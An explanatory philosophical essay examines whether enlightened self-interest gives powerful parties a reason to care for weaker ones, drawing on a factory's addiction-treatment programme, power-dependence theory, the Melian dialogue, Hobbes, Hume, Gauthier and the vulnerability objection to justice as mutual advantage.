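# Enlightened self-interest as a reason for the strong to care for the weak

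## The argument and the terms it uses

Enlightened self-interest is concern for one's own good that takes into account the long-run and indirect effects of how one treats others. Alexis de Tocqueville called it "self-interest rightly understood". One argument based on it is that the powerful should look after the weaker parties they depend on, because abandoning them will eventually harm the powerful too. If the argument is sound, it should hold for employers and workers, rulers and subjects, parents and children, and perhaps people and machines. A cable factory in Indiana is a convenient first case because the people who run it have explained their reasons in some detail.

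In 2016 the Belden plant in Richmond, Indiana, had 75 jobs to fill, and the share of applicants who failed its drug test had nearly tripled. The plant needs 450 people to run around the clock. According to KPBS's *Now Hiring* (2018), the shortage led to overtime pay and missed sales targets, and a third of the workforce was within five years of retirement. The company had turned away anyone who failed the test, but in February 2018 it began to pay for their treatment and promised a job to those who completed it.

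Treatment cost more than Belden's first estimate of $5,000 a head, because some patients had lost their driving licences and needed transport to the clinic, and nobody in the programme could operate a machine until they had been off drugs for a couple of months. Leah Tate, the vice president of human resources, spoke of "a lot more cost, a lot more hand-holding", but said the company would carry on. The Addiction Policy Forum's *Belden Pathways to Employment* reports that of the first 30 people to enter, 12 went on to operate machines, six were working in other roles, three were still in assessment or treatment and nine had left. These figures show that the programme produced workers, but they come from the company and there is no comparison group, so they cannot show that it paid for itself.

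Belden's reasoning, with the local detail taken out, has five premises:

1. The stronger party depends on the weaker party.
2. Neglect would damage what the stronger party depends on.
3. Replacing or coercing the weaker party would cost the stronger party more than caring for it.
4. The stronger party will still be there when the damage arrives.
5. The stronger party can foresee all this.

If all five are true, the stronger party has a reason to care for the weaker one that does not rely on kindness. The argument supports spending on care only up to the loss that care prevents. It also favours whatever kind of care keeps up the supply of what the stronger party needs, which for Belden was people sober enough to run a machine.

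Each premise is a factual claim, and any of them can be false even if the others are true. One premise is that neglect does damage. The UK Government's *Keep Britain Working Final Report* (2025), a review of health at work, estimated that one day's sickness absence costs an employer an average of £120 in lost profit, and that replacing a worker lost to ill-health costs over £11,000. Employees had a 96% chance of returning after four to six weeks away, but less than a 50% chance after more than a year. Some of that fall must be because the sickest people stay away longest, so the figures overstate what prompt help could achieve, but they still give employers a reason to act early.

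Firms can also respond to a labor shortage without treating anyone. Other employers in Belden's part of Indiana, facing the same shortage, were turning to machines. According to Belden's *Pathways to Employment*, others were cutting back their drug screening, which Belden ruled out for reasons of safety and quality. For a firm with simpler or less dangerous work, either option might well be cheaper than treatment.

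Foresight can fail less obviously when the people who ought to act know the consequences of inaction and still do nothing. Employees told the British review that they had been off sick for months with little or no contact from their employer. The review attributed this more to managers' fear of saying the wrong thing and ending up in front of a tribunal than to indifference.

### Damage that arrives late

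Care usually costs money now, while the harm from neglect comes later, so the argument depends on the stronger party still being there when it does. Belden planned to extend its programme to plants in Syracuse, New York, and Washington, Pennsylvania. The Washington plant closed permanently on 31 December 2021, affecting 60 workers, according to a notice from the Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry. The notice does not link the closure to the programme. But a company that expects to leave a town in two years has little to gain there from a recovery that takes 18 months.

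Economists and game theorists account for delay with a discount factor, the fraction of a payoff's value that remains when it arrives one period later. Suppose that treating a worker costs a company $5,000 today and saves it $8,000 three years from now. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the saving is worth 8,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = $5,832 today, which is more than the treatment costs. With a discount factor of 0.8, it is worth only $4,096, which is less. The company gains from treating the worker only if its discount factor is above about 0.855.

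A party can have a low discount factor without being short-sighted. *Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, explains that the party may care more about the near future than the distant future, or may care about both equally but face some chance in every period that the relationship will end. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. A discount factor of 0.8 can therefore describe an impatient manager, or a perfectly patient one who thinks there is a one in five chance each year that head office will shut the plant. Game Theory 101, an online course, adds that the number can also represent the time value of money. A stronger party may therefore neglect a weaker one because it has failed to think ahead, or because it has thought ahead and concluded that it will be gone.

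### Power and dependence

It can look odd to call one party both the more powerful and the dependent one. The sociologist Richard Emerson gave an account on which there is nothing odd about it. Power, argued Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, is a property of a relation between two parties and never of one party alone, so that "X has power" is an empty remark until someone adds over whom. He began with dependence. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can provide or withhold, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere, once the costs of going elsewhere are counted. How exactly the two factors combine he left to empirical research. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. The theory then joins the two ideas in a pair of equations, where P stands for power and D for dependence:

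Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

One party's power over another equals the second party's dependence on the first. A worker who could easily take another job nearby depends less on the present employer, so the employer has less power over the worker. A party's outside option is what it would get if the relationship ended, and a good outside option keeps its dependence low.

Emerson defined A's power advantage over B as Pab minus Pba, where each party's power equals the other's dependence on it. The stronger party is the one with the positive balance, which means it would lose less by harming or leaving the other than the other would lose by harming or leaving it. Whether the argument for care applies depends on the stronger party's own dependence, not on the size of its advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mine owner's dependence on the miners is 4 and theirs on the owner is 9, so the owner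 has an advantage of 5. If a landlord's dependence on a squatter is 0 and the squatter's on the landlord is 5, the landlord's advantage is also 5, but the landlord loses nothing if the squatter goes, so the argument gives the landlord no reason to care for the squatter.

The first premise is that the stronger party depends on the weaker. By the second equation, that dependence is the weaker party's power, so the premise implies that the weaker party already has some power. The argument therefore applies to people who are weak but not to people who are powerless.

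Dependence also changes, and the stronger party can change it on purpose. Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with and who take turns. A third child moves in and makes friends with one of them. The child with the new friend now needs the old playmate less, and Emerson predicted that the old playmate would slowly come under that child's domination, perhaps without either of them understanding why. The Indiana employers who bought machines reduced their dependence in a similar way. A party that discovers it depends on someone weaker has a reason to look after them, but also a reason to arrange not to need them. The five premises don't determine which it will act on first, since the third compares the costs only as they stand today.

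The weaker party can act to make the relation more equal. Emerson listed four ways in which an unequal relation moves back towards equality: the weaker party wants less of what the stronger one offers, the weaker party finds another source, the stronger party values the relation more (for instance because the weaker one gives it status), or the stronger party loses its alternatives. His example of the last was organised labour. It fits Belden rather well, because the company had several dozen empty posts to fill, which gave its applicants a good deal of power as a group, even though it could have spared any one applicant who failed the test.

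### Who depends on whom

Emerson's notation treats "I depend on them" and "they depend on me" as different quantities. The two are easy to confuse but can differ greatly. The British review's replacement cost of £11,000 is a rough measure of how much an employer depends on a worker. The same review estimated that leaving work through ill-health at the age of 22 can cost a person more than £1 million over a lifetime, about ninety times as much. The comparison is loose, because the second figure describes someone who stops working altogether, not someone who loses one job. An employer who reasons from self-interest counts the £11,000 and the sick days, but would count the £1 million only if it also cared about the worker or thought it owed the worker something.

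The two often pull in opposite directions. The more others depend on me, the more power I have over them, and the less I need to offer to keep them. But people ordinarily tend to think that being someone's only source of help makes the duty to help stronger, and the philosopher Robert Goodin built a theory of obligation on this kind of vulnerability. Louis Hubble, who had worked at Belden for 35 years when KPBS interviewed him, lost his sister to opioid addiction in 2012. She had also worked at the plant before moving to another career. Hubble thought a programme like Belden's might have saved her. Her need was as great as any later applicant's, but because she no longer worked there, the company had no evident self-interested reason to pay for her recovery.

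### What the argument is for

"Altruism" can refer to an act, a motive or a duty, and the argument bears on each differently. An altruistic act is any behaviour that benefits another, whatever the motive, such as a mother bear defending her cubs. An altruistic motive is the wish to benefit someone for that person's own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* points out that one act can have both this motive and a selfish one, as when a driver slows down near children because she does not want to hurt them and also does not want to be prosecuted. As a duty, altruism means that one ought to help others at least to some extent, even if that requires some sacrifice.

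The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes weak from strong altruism. An act is altruistic in the weak sense if the good of others is at least part of the motive, and in the strong sense if the agent also believes it involves some loss of his or her own well-being. Someone who only does what is best for himself could therefore be altruistic in the weak sense but never in the strong sense. The argument from enlightened self-interest can justify only weak altruism, because it recommends acts on the grounds that they benefit the person who does them.

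People use the argument in three ways, which match a distinction philosophers draw among reasons for action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which a person acts on. Explanatory reasons explain why the person acted, whether or not the person had them in mind.

Used as an explanation, the argument is that Belden paid for treatment because unfilled jobs were costing it sales. This causal claim is hard to establish. Belden described the programme as a way to fill vacancies that also helps "our community and neighbors", and Tate spoke of families who had worked at the plant for generations. Both motives were reasons to pay. Their relative importance would become clear only if circumstances changed so that one motive still gave Belden a reason to pay and the other did not, for example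 if it suddenly had plenty of sober applicants.

Someone who uses the argument as a motive presents it to the strong, such as a board of directors or a king, hoping they will act on it. It then matters whether the premises are true of them and whether they can be persuaded. It may also matter to the weak whether self-interest is the reason they are cared for.

The moral use is the most ambitious, since it claims that the stronger party ought to care for the weaker because doing so is to its own advantage. The five premises show only that care is prudent, so the moral use needs a further premise that connects prudence with obligation.

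None of the three uses requires egoism. Psychological egoism is the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. The argument requires only that the stronger party cares about its own welfare to some degree. Ethical egoism is the claim that an act is morally right if and only if, and because, it maximises the agent's self-interest. Someone can accept the argument and still hold that there are other and better reasons for care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) lists a third kind, rational egoism, which makes the same claim as ethical egoism about what one ought to do but does not restrict the "ought" to morality. An ethical egoist could supply the missing moral premise, but would have no duty to anyone whose welfare does not affect the egoist's own.

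### The kinds of evidence

Whether self-interest can justify care, and whether it is a decent reason to care for someone, are philosophical questions that experiments cannot settle. Game theory can be used to calculate exactly how patient a stronger party must be before restraint benefits it, and how small a share the weaker party may then receive, assuming both pursue their own payoffs. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people behave that way by removing the weaker player's power to retaliate and measuring how the stronger player's generosity changes. Studies of couples and of parents and children cover decades of mutual dependence, which no laboratory game does, but they seldom isolate a cause. The history of employers, rulers and aid donors involves the largest stakes but has the worst controls, since rulers, for example, are not randomly assigned to countries. There is little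 evidence yet about people and AI systems, and much of the case rests on forecasts of who will need whom.

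## The philosophical case that restraint serves the strong

In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 heavy infantry against Melos, a small Aegean island that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. Before doing any damage, the generals sent envoys to talk to the island's leaders. Thucydides gives the conversation in book 5 of his history of the war (English translation hosted by Fordham University). The envoys refused to discuss justice, saying that right is in question only between equals in power, and told the Melians to talk about interests instead.

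The Melians argued that anyone in danger should be able to appeal to what is fair, and that Athens had as much at stake in this as anyone, since its own fall would be a signal for "the heaviest vengeance". They also warned that every other neutral city would look at Melos, expect to be attacked next, and become an enemy of Athens.

Athens could easily do without Melos, and neither argument assumes otherwise. But Athens might one day need mercy from whoever defeated it, so it depended on a custom of sparing the weak. Meanwhile, it needed the neutrals, who were watching, to stay neutral.

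The Athenian envoys accepted that their empire might end, but replied that a rival power such as Sparta is less terrible to the people it defeats than subjects who rise up against their rulers. Their own subjects, they said, would take mercy towards a weak island as a sign of fear. They were less worried about the mainland neutrals, who were free and in no hurry to arm. This argument also relied on the long-run and indirect effects of how Athens treated others, but it favoured conquest. The envoys offered to let Melos keep its land if it paid tribute, and pointed out that Athens too would gain by not destroying it. They told the Melians, "Your strongest arguments depend upon hope and the future", but the Melians trusted in the gods and in Sparta, and refused.

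The siege lasted into the winter. When the Melians surrendered, the Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery, and later sent 500 colonists to live on the island.

### What happened when Athens fell

In 405 BC the Spartan admiral Lysander defeated the Athenians at Aegospotami. Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens* explains that Athens lost control of the sea and could no longer import food. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that nobody slept the night the news arrived, and that people mourned for themselves far more than for the dead, because they expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and several other small peoples. During the siege that followed, the same expectation helped keep them from asking for peace while many in the city starved.

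Athens and Sparta eventually negotiated. Xenophon reports that the Corinthians, the Thebans and many other Greeks wanted Athens destroyed. The Spartans said they would not enslave a city that had done Greece great service in its worst danger, the Persian wars. They demanded instead that Athens tear down its long walls and the walls of its port, hand over all but twelve of its ships, take back its exiles, and obey Sparta in war and foreign policy.

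Athens' fall did bring calls for revenge, as the Melians had warned, but Sparta was a fairly mild conqueror, as the envoys had predicted. Sparta said it spared Athens because of the city's past service to others, which gives the Melians some indirect support. The envoys at Melos had declined even to mention the Persian wars because they thought nobody would listen. But Sparta also had a selfish reason, since an obedient ally was worth more to it than a ruin. Sparing Melos would hardly have saved the fleet at Aegospotami. Thucydides was in exile during the talks and lived to see Athens lose, so the Melians' warning may owe something to hindsight.

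The argument did not persuade the envoys. They understood it, accepted that Athens could fall, and said they were content to take the risk. They were weighing an immediate gain against a loss that might never come. Even if they had known when it would come, a discount factor of 0.9 a year would have reduced a loss eleven years away to about 31% of its full weight.

### Hobbes and the Foole

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who had translated Thucydides, wanted a reason for restraint that did not depend on such a reversal of fortune. In *Leviathan* (1651), he defined a covenant as an agreement in which at least one side performs later and the other trusts it in the meantime. He held that justice is keeping valid covenants, and that covenants become valid only where some power can enforce them. Athens and Melos had no covenant and no common ruler, so by this definition the massacre was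 not unjust. Hobbes set out to prove the narrower claim that breaking a covenant is always against the breaker's own interest.

Hobbes's opponent is the Foole, who appears in chapter 15 (*Of Other Laws of Nature* in the Standard Ebooks edition). The Foole grants that people call breaking covenants unjust, but he asks why it should be unreasonable when it benefits the breaker, particularly when he gains so much that he need no longer fear what anyone else can do to him. A very strong party might well ask the same question, and one of the Foole's examples is seizing a kingdom.

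Hobbes first limits the dispute to cases where the other side has already performed, or where some power will make it perform. He then argues that whether an act is reasonable depends on what the person could foresee, so a breach that turns out well by luck was still foolish. Where everyone is a potential enemy, he claims, nobody can survive by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs confederates. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks such breaches reasonable, so people who have united for their defence would take him in, or keep him, only by mistake. He cannot reasonably stake his life on other people's mistakes, since he will die if they throw him out. Hobbes adds that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win the kingdom, and that if he does win it, he teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

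Hobbes's reply to the Foole depends on the claim that nobody can do without confederates. He supports it in chapter 13, where he writes that people differ in strength and wit, but the weakest is still strong enough to kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. If a party were safe from such attacks and could defend itself alone, it would lose nothing by being expelled and would not need others to accept it by mistake, so Hobbes would have no reply left. Even a king who needs his guards has a reason to keep faith with them, but that alone gives him no reason to keep faith with the peasants.

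Hobbes anticipated the objection that people are not naturally equal. Even if nature has made them unequal, he wrote, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone must acknowledge equality anyway. This argument works if the strong need peace. The Melians thought themselves entitled to equal terms and held out for them, but Athens did not need peace with them and could refuse.

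Most of this concerns promises, not care. Hobbes comes closest to care in the chapter with his fifth law of nature, which condemns anyone who insists on keeping things he doesn't need and others do. His reason is again prudential. People will do whatever they can to get what they need to survive, so the hoarder is to blame for the war that follows. This is a real argument for the rich to feed the poor, but its strength depends on how dangerous the poor are.

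### The sensible knave

Hume described a "sensible knave" in the last section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule and usually follows it, but he breaks it whenever a particular breach will enrich him without doing much harm to his society. Even among equals, Hobbes's reply to the Foole has little force against him, because he lives under a working government, picks his moments, and, unlike the Foole, does not intend to declare his principles to anyone.

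Hume admitted that a man who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will be hard to satisfy, but he offered three considerations. Honest people enjoy peace of mind and a good opinion of themselves. Knaves who mean to cheat in moderation tend to meet a temptation too large to resist, and then lose their reputation for good. And even a knave who is never caught has traded his character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". The first and third considerations appeal to feelings that the knave may lack. Only the second could move someone with no conscience, and it depends on how often knaves overreach, for which Hume's only evidence was common observation.

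Hume thought the difficulty was peculiar to justice, by which he meant chiefly respect for property and promises. Kindness was another matter. A generous act costs no more than any other way of spending money, he argued, and it brings a pleasant feeling at the time, a pleasant memory afterwards and other people's goodwill. On this view care for the weak needs no threat behind it, since the carer enjoys it. But Hume added that people who fall short in kindness do so because they do not feel kind, and would mostly be glad to. An argument about their interests can't do much about that. (He also held that justice proper would not extend to creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, which is a separate problem.)

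### Becoming someone who keeps agreements

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier wanted to answer the Foole and the knave without relying on conscience. He started from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) compared two dispositions people might bring to it. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for himself. A constrained maximizer keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with others disposed to do the same, even when she would gain more by cheating. Darwall (2022) explains that in any other situation she pursues her own advantage.

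The constrained maximizer may still come out ahead, because people who can see what she is like will make agreements with her that they would not offer a known cheat. How well she does depends on how much they can see. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, detect their real intentions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people who keep an agreement get 10 each and that anyone without an agreement gets 4. A cheat who deceives an honest partner gets 15 and leaves the partner with 0. Half the population is honest, meaning they are constrained maximizers, and the rest are cheats. When two honest people meet, they recognise each other 80% of the time and otherwise get 4 each. When a cheat meets an honest person, the cheat succeeds in deceiving them 20% of the time.

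An honest person can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 from meeting another honest person, and 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from meeting a cheat. The average is 6.0. A cheat can expect 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 from an honest person and 4 from another cheat, which averages 5.1. Honesty pays better here, but it would not if cheats were harder to spot or honest people were rarer:

| Honest share of population | Chance a cheat deceives an honest person | Honest person expects | Cheat expects |
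| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 40% | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 20% | 3.76 | 4.22 |

More generally, let r be the share of people who are honest, p the chance that two honest people recognise each other, and q the chance that a cheat deceives an honest person. With these payoffs, honesty does better than cheating when 6pr is greater than 11qr + 4q(1 − r). If half the population is honest and p is 0.8, honesty does better as long as q is below 0.32.

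Both people in the example start with 4. If one were strong enough to take 11 from the other by force, an agreement worth 10 would not interest him. Gauthier ruled this out with a condition he adapted from John Locke, that nobody may enter the bargain from a position gained by making others worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the condition matters because people will not reliably comply with terms that began in coercion. This gives someone strong a reason to accept the condition only if he needs willing compliance, and he does not if he can easily enforce the terms. People with nothing to contribute fall outside Gauthier's bargain.

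A strong party may also mistreat the weak openly without suffering for it. All of Greece could see how Athens treated small cities, yet the last of its allies, except Samos, deserted it only after it had lost its fleet.

The main objection would apply even if everyone were perfectly easy to read. Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In his example, you and I are alone on a desert island and can read each other completely. You make yourself into someone who always carries out threats, hoping to enslave me with a bomb. I protect myself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Becoming a threat-ignorer was sensible, but it would be absurd to call it rational for me to ignore this threat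 and die.

Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, but he later said that people need not stick to a disposition once it has plainly failed to make their lives go better. Parfit then changed the story so that being a threat-ignorer had already saved my life once. In that case the disposition has been good for me on the whole, so by Gauthier's revised rule I should still keep the coconut and die. Gauthier could retreat further and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is good for me. But trustworthiness is useful to me while I am negotiating an agreement, and once the other side has done its part, a quick and secret breach may serve me better, which is the knave's objection again.

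Gauthier had replied to the knave that a really trustworthy person is unable to take advantage of the exceptions, and rightly judges such conduct irrational. Parfit answered that being unable to do otherwise does not make an act rational. If I couldn't bring myself to hand over the coconut, that wouldn't make keeping it rational. Parfit seems to be right. By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing the parties as constrained maximizers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed a different conception of rational action, on which rational people cooperate to reach an outcome that nobody could improve for one party without making another worse off.

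Parfit's objection weakens the theory of rationality more than the practical advice. He agreed that ordinary self-interest would recommend becoming trustworthy if people could see through us. So a strong party still has a selfish reason to become reliable before it makes any agreements, if others can read its intentions and it needs their willing cooperation. The weaker party is then safer with a partner who keeps agreements by habit than with one who recalculates its interest each time. Repeated dealings can also give a strong party a reason to keep its agreements, even if it lacks that habit.

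### Self-interest as a public teaching

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French political thinker who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, believed he had seen such habits form on a national scale. In *Democracy in America*, he wrote that aristocrats had liked to talk of selfless duty, but American moralists had given that up and taught that sacrifices for others are as necessary to the person who makes them as to the person who benefits. He chose not to go into the moralists' reasons and said only that they had convinced their countrymen. His testimony is therefore about whether people believed the doctrine and how it affected them, and is no evidence that the doctrine is true.

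Tocqueville thought the effects of the doctrine of enlightened self-interest were modest and useful. It "produces no great acts of self-sacrifice", but it prompts small acts of self-denial every day, and these build habits of moderation, foresight and self-command. It could not make anyone virtuous by itself. He expected that if it governed the whole moral world, both extraordinary virtue and gross depravity would become rarer. He also thought that it depended on education, because ignorant people would pursue their interests stupidly. It would be "very insufficient" if it looked only to this life, since many sacrifices are never repaid here. For those he looked to religion, which promises repayment in the next world.

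Tocqueville suspected that Americans exaggerated how far the doctrine of enlightened self-interest guided them. He noticed that, like people elsewhere, they sometimes helped others on a generous impulse, but they preferred to credit their philosophy. Their accounts of their motives are therefore weak evidence that they acted from self-interest.

He linked the doctrine's appeal to the growing equality of conditions, and he heard it mostly from free citizens who might need one another's help. At the time of his visit, Americans held about two million people in slavery. The slaveholders depended heavily on enslaved people's labour but could compel it, and hearing every day that virtue is useful did not lead them to give up slavery.

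## The weaker party with nothing to offer

American slaveholders needed the people they enslaved, but some people are weaker still, because the powerful neither need anything from them nor have any reason to fear them. Hume imagined a whole species in this position in *Of Justice*, a section of the *Enquiry* that comes before the passage on the sensible knave. These creatures live among us and can reason, but they are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us. He also thought the creatures could own nothing, since they would have to give up whatever we wanted.

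Hume reached this conclusion by asking when rules of justice are useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother with property, and after a shipwreck nobody blames a survivor for grabbing whatever will save him, whoever owns it. Rules protecting the feeble creatures would be just as useless, he argued, because the strong suffer no inconvenience from taking what they like. The rules would be very useful to the creatures, but Hume did not count that because he thought society "supposes a degree of equality", so we could not form one with them.

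Hume wrote that animals are plainly in this position. He said that Europeans in America had been tempted to imagine that the native peoples were too, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. His wording suggests that the Europeans were mistaken, but he did not explain how. If power alone determines who is owed justice, colonists with enough guns were not mistaken. Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, finds it difficult to know how Hume would have shown that their conduct was unjust as well as inhumane.

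How much the creatures lose by this depends on what humanity is worth to them. Sugden thinks it could be worth a good deal. In his earlier *Treatise*, Hume held that a father has a duty to look after his children and that a rich man has a duty to give some of his surplus to people in need, and Sugden takes the father's duty to be as strict as the duty to repay a debt. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, is less hopeful, because people can feel the humanity Hume describes for everyone, but in practice it moves them to act mainly for those close to them. Sugden mentions that the law in eighteenth-century Britain obliged every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes. This supports his view in that the poor did get relief, and Zagorac's in that it took a law and a tax to provide it and each parish supported only its own poor.

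Gauthier accepted a similar exclusion. In *Morals by Agreement* he put animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, explains that they are excluded by what the German philosopher Peter Stemmer calls the power condition, under which others have a reason to make terms only with someone who can harm them or give them something they could not easily get otherwise. Being unable to sign a contract would not exclude them, because the contract is hypothetical and we can ask what a baby, for example, would agree to if it were able. Eggers finds the reasoning behind the power condition in Hobbes too, who left it to the sovereign to decide whether a badly deformed newborn was a human being, and who held that a mother is naturally free to feed her baby or abandon it.

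### The vulnerability objection

Justice as mutual advantage is the view that the rules of justice are those that benefit everyone who is party to them. According to the vulnerability objection, some people will always need more from the common stock than they can add to it, and they pose no threat to it either. The others gain nothing by sharing with them, so on this view justice does not require the others to share. But surely justice does require that such people get a share, at the very least enough to live on. If so, justice as mutual advantage is mistaken. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, adds that the objection concerns anyone whose inclusion leaves the others with less, not only the few people who can do nothing at all.

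Allen Buchanan's "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990) traces the problem to the basis of people's rights. On a reciprocity view, only people who can contribute to a cooperative scheme have a right to its benefits, whereas a subject-centred view grounds basic rights in something else about the person, such as having needs. Buchanan also argued that the ability to contribute depends partly on the scheme. Someone who cannot read would struggle in an office but might do well on a farm. Whoever designs the scheme therefore helps decide who counts as a contributor, and the designers cannot use a rule for dividing benefits among contributors to determine which scheme would be fair.

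The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, extended the objection to carers. Her *Love's Labor* (1999) criticises John Rawls, the most influential modern theorist of the social contract, for assuming that all citizens are fully cooperating members of society throughout their lives. Everyone begins life dependent, and someone has to care for them. A carer works as hard as anyone, but she has less time to earn and cannot bargain only for herself, because she must put another person's needs first. A theory that leaves out the dependent person will therefore treat the carer unfairly too.

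Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that contract theories confuse who chooses society's principles with whom those principles are for. The people who choose must be able to reason and bargain, but that does not mean the principles should protect only them. This criticism is persuasive against Rawls, who wanted fair terms, but less so against Gauthier, whose bargainers protect only themselves because nothing else would be in their interest.

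*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) separates three complaints that critics tend to mix. The first is that rules of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, which a single example of such rules protecting them would refute. The second is that the rules do not guarantee protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this, so a defender has to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. The third is that protection is improbable, which depends on facts about how societies work.

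Gauthier replied bluntly to the demand for a guarantee. He wrote that a reader whose moral intuitions rebel should ask what weight those intuitions can have if morality is to be part of rational choice. Whether this reply is good enough depends on the theory's purpose. A theory meant to explain why societies have the rules they have does not need a guarantee, but there is more reason to insist on one if the theory is meant to establish what the strong owe the weak, because protection is likely to lapse for the people who need it most.

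### A convention of helping everyone

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argued that justice as mutual advantage can protect people who have nothing to offer. He argued that the objection that it cannot presupposes a contribution requirement, which restricts the benefits of justice to people who can and do contribute. He claimed that the theory can do without this requirement, since its rules can penalise people who could contribute but refuse, and still give a share to people who cannot.

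His example is a game that he developed further in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019) and that Eriksson describes. The game repeats, with no known last round. In each round, players are paired and given roles at random. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other player. An active recipient can accept or reject the offer, and rejecting it destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient cannot reject the offer and gets whatever the provider chooses to give. (Experimenters call these two situations the ultimatum game and the dictator game.) Most players move between the roles, but a few may be inactive all their lives.

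A selfish provider is tempted to give nothing to an inactive recipient, who cannot retaliate, so the other players retaliate instead. Everyone starts out innocent, and a provider who offers an innocent player less than half becomes guilty. From then on, other providers offer the guilty player nothing, and active recipients reject any offer from that player, however generous. If everyone else follows these rules, a provider does best to give half to an inactive recipient.

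The threat works only if players know who is guilty, the game is likely enough to continue, and recipients are willing to turn down a good offer to punish. Players must also be inactive often enough to want the protection. Vanderschraaf calculated this threshold for a very unlucky player, who is paired with an inactive recipient every time she is the provider. Even she is better off if providers share with everyone than if they share only with active players, as long as she is inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

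This is a form of insurance, and it easily covers temporary weakness. Van Schoelandt remarks that hardly any society can have held that people lose their claims to justice every night when they fall asleep. Anyone who sleeps has a reason to want sleepers protected. Most people can also expect to be ill at some point, and everyone has been a child.

Eriksson's criticism concerns people who will never be providers. Ordinary players do better by sharing with everyone than by sharing with no inactive players, but they would do better still by excluding only the permanently inactive, because the same good would be divided among fewer people.

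The burden of including them is easiest to see in a simpler game. Sugden based it on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workmates held a collection for anyone who was off sick. In the game, a worker who refuses to give loses his good standing and gets no help until he contributes again. To represent Vanderschraaf's idea, Sugden adds some vulnerable members who fall sick like everyone else but can never contribute, and who always count as in good standing.

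In an example with invented numbers, one of ten workmates, picked at random, falls sick each period. Each helper loses 1, and the sick person gains 2 from each helper. One of the ten is vulnerable and can never help. An able worker has a one in ten chance of being sick and receiving 2 from each of the eight other able workers, an average of 1.6 a period. If the scheme covers everyone, he loses 1 in nine periods out of ten, so his average net gain is 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7. If it leaves out the vulnerable workmate, he loses 1 in only eight periods out of ten, and his net gain rises to 0.8. The vulnerable workmate gains an average of 1.8 a period if included and nothing if left out.

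| Vulnerable members out of ten | Able worker's gain if the scheme helps everyone | Able worker's gain if it helps only able workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

With no scheme, everyone gains 0. The able workers therefore do better with an inclusive scheme than with none if fewer than half the members are vulnerable, but they always do best with an exclusive one.

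Either scheme can last once it is in place. Where the rule includes one vulnerable member, an able worker who refuses to help her saves 1 but may fall sick before he has restored his good standing. With these numbers, refusing benefits him only if the chance of the scheme ending after each period is above about 41%. Where the rule excludes her, nobody punishes a worker for ignoring her, so he has no selfish reason to help. Eriksson observes that suitable punishments can sustain almost any behaviour among selfish people. Vanderschraaf needs, but in Eriksson's view lacks, a reason for such people to set up punishments that protect the permanently vulnerable.

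Sugden objects that helping the vulnerable is not mutually advantageous. He imagines aid schemes growing out of private agreements between two people, like Hume's two farmers who help with each other's harvests. A person who could give aid would never make such an agreement with a person who could not. But Sugden accepts that everyone prefers the inclusive scheme to no scheme, if there are not too many vulnerable members. The scheme can therefore benefit everyone in it, even though the vulnerable members receive aid and give none.

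Vanderschraaf seems to have answered the complaint that protection is impossible, if it is enough that everyone does better than they would with no rules. Protection is still not guaranteed, because the exclusive scheme is just as stable, and he has not shown that protection is probable. In his game, a selfish person has a reason to go along with an inclusive rule that others already enforce, but not a reason to propose one.

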